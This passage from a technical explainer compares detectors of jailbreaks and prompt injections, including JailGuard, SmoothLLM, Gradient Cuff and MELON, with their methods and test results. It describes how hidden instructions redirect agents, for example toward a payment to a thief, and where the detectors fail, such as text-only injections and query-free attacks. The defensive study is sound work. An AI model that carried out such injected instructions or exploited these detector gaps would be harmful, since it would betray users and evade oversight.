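A rule that allows a few alarms works better. If the operator blocks anyone with three alarms in five submissions, an honest user whose images each have an independent 6% chance of a false alarm would trigger the rule in about 0.2% of sets of five. An attacker whose images each have an independent 88% chance of raising an alarm would be blocked if the first three all did so. The chance that at least one of those three gets through is 1 − 0.88³, or 32%, which is still high when a single wrong answer could have serious consequences.

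The rule would be less effective in practice. False alarms tend to cluster, so an honest user with a poor camera might trigger the rule quickly. An attacker could spread attempts over several accounts or mix them with ordinary images. Per-account limits therefore help most where new accounts are expensive or tied to a verified identity.

Other systems instead search the query history for attacks, and can catch an attacker who builds an image by sending the service many similar versions. But Shen and colleagues point out that such systems fail completely against adversarial images made without querying the target model, for example on another network. The attacker may then need to submit only one image, which leaves no pattern of retries to detect or limit.

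## Comparing passes in language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A detector therefore can't compare two answers by subtracting one short probability vector from another, and each extra pass can mean generating hundreds of tokens. The model may also give different answers to the same unaltered prompt, whereas an image classifier almost always gives the same output for the same image.

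The attacks are different too. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model write something it would normally refuse to. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

### Measuring the distance between two answers

Comparing answers word for word doesn't work, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" would count as different. The detectors below use three other measures.

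The simplest feature to compare is whether the model refused. The detector searches each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and records a 1 or a 0. This works for many jailbreaks but not for prompt injections, which usually change the task without causing a refusal.

A second measure turns each answer into an embedding that represents its meaning. For answers with embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

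$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

As in Falcon's score, 1 minus the similarity can serve as a distance.

The third measure applies to agents, which are models that act by calling tools such as an email program. A tool call has a function and its arguments, for example a payment with an amount and a recipient. The text of a call that pays a thief is nearly identical to one that pays a friend, so the detector's designer has to choose which arguments to compare. For emails, MELON compares the recipients and ignores the message.

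### Clean runs already differ

Most chatbots choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Even then, two runs can differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3).

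Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch and still change with the batch's size. The same prompt sent twice may therefore produce slightly different logits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change the chosen token when the top two scores are nearly equal. The model then predicts every later token from different preceding text. If each token had a 0.1% chance of switching, a 300-token answer would have a 26% chance of at least one switch.

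*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so answers vary most when no token is close to certain. Agents' actions also vary. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which ten runs of the same task produced an average of 2.0 to 4.2 different action sequences.

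Operators can remove the numerical variation if they accept slower inference. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from the company Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The software doesn't remove the variation from random sampling at higher temperatures.

### Why the threshold depends on clean runs

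A perturbed answer differs from the clean one partly because of the perturbation and partly because any two runs differ. A threshold below the usual distance between clean runs would flag prompts on which the perturbation had no effect. The table gives made-up distances for three prompts.

| Prompt | Between two clean runs | Between a clean and a perturbed run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign factual question | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
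| Benign request for group names | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Attack | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

No threshold on the clean-to-perturbed distance catches the attack without also flagging the request for names. A threshold of 0.2 on the increase separates them.

Calibrating the whole detector on benign prompts accounts for the variation on average, but open-ended prompts then raise the threshold for all other prompts. Measuring the increase over the variation between clean runs gives each prompt its own baseline, but it requires at least one more clean run. A single pair of clean runs also gives only a rough estimate of how much a prompt's answers vary.

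### JailGuard: how far the answers diverge

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, leave out the reference pass and compare the perturbed passes with one another. For a text prompt, the detector does the following:

1. It makes eight altered copies. For each copy, it randomly chooses between inserting punctuation, inserting placeholders (mostly into sentences with many repeated words), and translating the prompt into another language and back.
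2. It runs the model on all eight copies.
3. It turns each answer into an average of its word embeddings and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of answers.
4. For each answer, it divides the eight similarities by their sum, which gives a list that adds up to 1.
5. It compares the lists in pairs and flags the prompt if any two differ by 0.02 or more.

The comparison in the last step uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two lists P and Q is

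$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Suppose there are three answers. The first two have a similarity of 0.98, and the third, a refusal, has a similarity of 0.5 to each. The lists are about (0.403, 0.395, 0.202), (0.395, 0.403, 0.202) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The divergence is about 0.0002 between the first two but 0.19 between the first and the third, so the detector flags the prompt. If every answer is a refusal, the divergence is tiny, so JailGuard has a separate rule that flags such prompts.

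Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on GPT-3.5 with 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompt injections and 6,000 benign prompts. It caught 86.1% of the attacks and flagged 13.8% of the benign prompts. On MiniGPT-4, which also accepts images, it caught 88.3% of 400 attacks and flagged about 21% of 600 benign inputs. The team chose the threshold and the mix of changes using 70% of the same data, so performance on new data may be worse.

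Some false alarms came from ordinary variation in the model's answers. A request to suggest names for a friendly chat group gets different names every time, whether or not the detector alters the request. In one case, even a question about which pole Antarctica is at produced a divergence of 0.11, more than five times the threshold, because some answers were worded very differently.

More copies make this problem worse, since a single unusual pair is enough to trigger an alarm. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 32 form 496. In a smaller test, raising the number of copies from 2 to 32 increased the detection rate from 66% to 100%, but overall accuracy usually peaked between 6 and 14 copies.

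### SmoothLLM: a vote instead of a distance

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong et al., 2023) also runs the model on altered copies of a prompt. It randomly inserts or replaces a certain percentage of the characters in each copy, then checks whether each answer is a successful jailbreak, rather than measuring how much the answers differ. If more than half are jailbreaks, it returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the safe answers.

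The method therefore tries to undo the attack, as randomized smoothing does for images. GCG, an attack that adds a string of seemingly random characters to a harmful request, succeeded 98% of the time on the open model Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, also an open model. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, both rates fell below 1%. Against PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

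A vote can miss a difference that JailGuard would catch. If one altered copy leads to a refusal and seven lead to harmful answers, the vote returns a harmful answer, while JailGuard raises an alarm. But a vote ignores harmless differences in wording, which cause many of JailGuard's false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two rules on the same altered prompts. Voting on refusals caught 41.8% of the attacks, and divergence caught 86.1%. Their precision figures imply that voting flagged about 5% of benign prompts, compared with 13.8% for divergence, so part of JailGuard's gain came with more false alarms. Also, half of the attacks were prompt injections, which a search for refusals can hardly detect.

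SmoothLLM's answers are also worse because the model never receives the original prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, replacing a block of 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that answers the original prompt if the vote classifies it as safe. This variant avoided a similar loss on another test.

### Gradient Cuff: ten runs, then a hundred

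*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) measures how often the model refuses a prompt and how much that rate changes under noise. In the first stage, the detector runs the prompt ten times with random sampling and rejects it if the model refuses in more than half of the runs.

Prompts that pass go to a second stage. The detector draws ten random vectors and adds each one, multiplied by 0.02, to the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens. It runs the model ten times for each vector, or 100 times in total. With f as the share of answers that are not refusals, e as the token embeddings, μ = 0.02 and u₁ to u₁₀ as the random vectors, it computes

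$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{f(e + \mu u_i) - f(e)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

The detector estimates the gradient of f, whose length measures how sharply the refusal rate changes around the prompt. It rejects the prompt if this length exceeds a threshold set on benign prompts.

Part of this length comes from differences between clean runs. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and the noise has no effect. Two estimates based on ten runs each will still typically differ by about 20 percentage points, while estimates for a benign prompt that the model never refuses won't differ. The second stage may therefore partly detect prompts that the model refuses only some of the time, even if noise doesn't change how often it refuses them. That could still be useful, since Hu and colleagues observe that models often refuse a malicious prompt on one run and answer it on another.

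They tested six kinds of jailbreak, each based on 100 harmful instructions, along with 100 benign prompts. The rates include refusals by the model itself.

| Model | Stages used | Attacks refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | First only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Both | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | First only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Both | 74.3% | 3.4% |

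Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks without any defence, so the first stage added little. The false positive rates are also imprecise because they are based on only 100 benign prompts.

The two stages save little computation on normal traffic because the detector can stop early only by rejecting a prompt, whereas DNNShield can also stop early when an input looks benign. On Llama 2, at least 98.8% of benign prompts went on to the second stage, so benign prompts averaged about 109 runs each. Batching the runs reduces the delay. A prompt rejected in the first stage took 2.3 times as long as an undefended answer, and all 110 runs took 11.2 times as long.

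### MELON: agreement as the warning sign

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for prompt injections by running an agent with and without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from instructions in the material it read.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent, and the agent opens the bill. If the bill is genuine, the agent proposes a payment to the landlord. The masked run replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it, so the agent writes a summary and calls no tool. Because the runs disagree, the payment goes ahead. If someone has hidden an instruction in the bill to send money to another account, both runs may propose that payment, and their agreement raises an alarm.

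The detector repeats this comparison before each action:

1. It puts all the tool outputs so far into one block of text, leaves out the agent's earlier actions, and replaces the user's request with the neutral prompt.
2. It runs the model on this masked version and stores any tool calls.
3. It compares each call from the original run with every stored call, using the cosine similarity of short descriptions of the calls.
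4. It raises an alarm if any similarity is above 0.8.

The detector keeps calls from earlier steps because the two runs may carry out the injected task at different times. The original agent may first finish part of the user's task, while the masked agent has only the injected task to do.

MELON may miss an attack if two runs carry out the same injected task in different ways, because their similarity falls. Random variation has the opposite effect on JailGuard. A looser matching rule helps MELON, but under a very loose one, a payment to a friend could count as a match for a payment to a thief. In practice, moving the threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 barely changed the results.

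Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases and 97 simulated user tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. They used four styles of injection and reported how often attacks fully succeeded, rather than a detection rate.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06% | 0.24% |
| o3-mini | 15.78% | 0.95% |
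| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.50% | 1.27% |

On GPT-4o, MELON flagged nine of the 97 benign tasks, or 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these cases real security risks, but the user's task still doesn't get done. The agent completed 66 of the tasks with MELON and 78 without it. False alarms can explain at most nine of the 12 lost tasks, because MELON doesn't change the original run unless it raises an alarm. The other three were probably lost to variation between runs, even though the team set the temperature to zero.

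MELON also can't detect an attack that works without a tool call. Of 66 attacks it missed, 48 worked through the text of the answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. In another 10, the original run reused information it already had, while the masked run called a tool to fetch it again.

The paper also gives an error bound for a version that averages the similarity over n different neutral prompts. If an attack's expected similarity is m and the threshold is θ, with m above θ, the chance of missing it is at most

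$$\exp\left(-2n(m-\theta)^2\right)$$

With m = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, this is about 0.03%. But if m is below the threshold, as it would be for an attack that uses only text, more masked runs make a miss *more* likely.

### The results side by side

Robey and colleagues don't report detection rates, so the table takes SmoothLLM's from the other two teams' tests. "Runs" means model runs for detection.

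| Detector | Model | Runs | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| SmoothLLM, JailGuard's test | GPT-3.5 | 4 to 8 | 45.0% | 6.1% |
| Gradient Cuff | Llama 2 7B | 10 or 110 | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| SmoothLLM, Gradient Cuff's test | Llama 2 7B | 110 | 76.3% | 0.4% |
| Gradient Cuff | Vicuna 7B | 10 or 110 | 74.3% | 3.4% |
| SmoothLLM, Gradient Cuff's test | Vicuna 7B | 110 | 41.3% | 0.0% |
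| MELON | GPT-4o | 1 extra per step | Not reported | 9.3% |

SmoothLLM's low false positive rates don't reflect some of the damage to its answers. In Gradient Cuff's test, with 20% of the characters replaced, Llama 2 scored 27.1% on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing would score 25%.

Detector-aware attacks had little effect on language-model detectors in some tests but greatly reduced detection in others. An attacker may not need to target the detector, since *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that fluent jailbreaks can survive paraphrasing and changes to individual characters.

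### Newer comparisons and earlier stopping

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses MELON's test. It keeps the user's request, weakens any instructions in the outside material, and checks whether the agent still proposes the same tool call. A different call suggests an attack, so random variation causes false alarms instead of missed attacks. To limit false alarms, the detector replays the agent's earlier steps exactly and accepts calls with the same intent even if their wording differs. On four models and two benchmarks, no standard attack succeeded. The agents completed about 3% fewer benign tasks and used about twice as many tokens.

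*AgentSentry* (2026) combines both ideas. It can replay a step in four versions, with the user's request visible or masked and the tool output original or cleaned. The detector runs the two versions with the original output first. It can also repeat each version to help distinguish the effect of a change from ordinary variation between runs.

Checking whether the parts of a single answer are consistent doesn't replace a second pass. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested such a check on models that control robots, scoring how well the robot's written plan matched its instructions. With Gaussian noise in the camera image, the check's AUROC was 0.463, slightly worse than guessing. The paper attributes this to the noisy image affecting the plan and the action together, so that they remain consistent with each other.

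With long answers, a detector can also stop partway through a pass. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) checks a model's uncertainty every 250 tokens and stops when the uncertainty suggests that the question has no proper answer, while controlling how often it interrupts valid questions. A detector could end a perturbed pass once its answer had clearly diverged from the clean one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) stops sampling in model evaluations once an estimate is precise enough. The same rule could set the number of clean runs for each prompt, with few for a factual question and more for a request whose answers vary widely.
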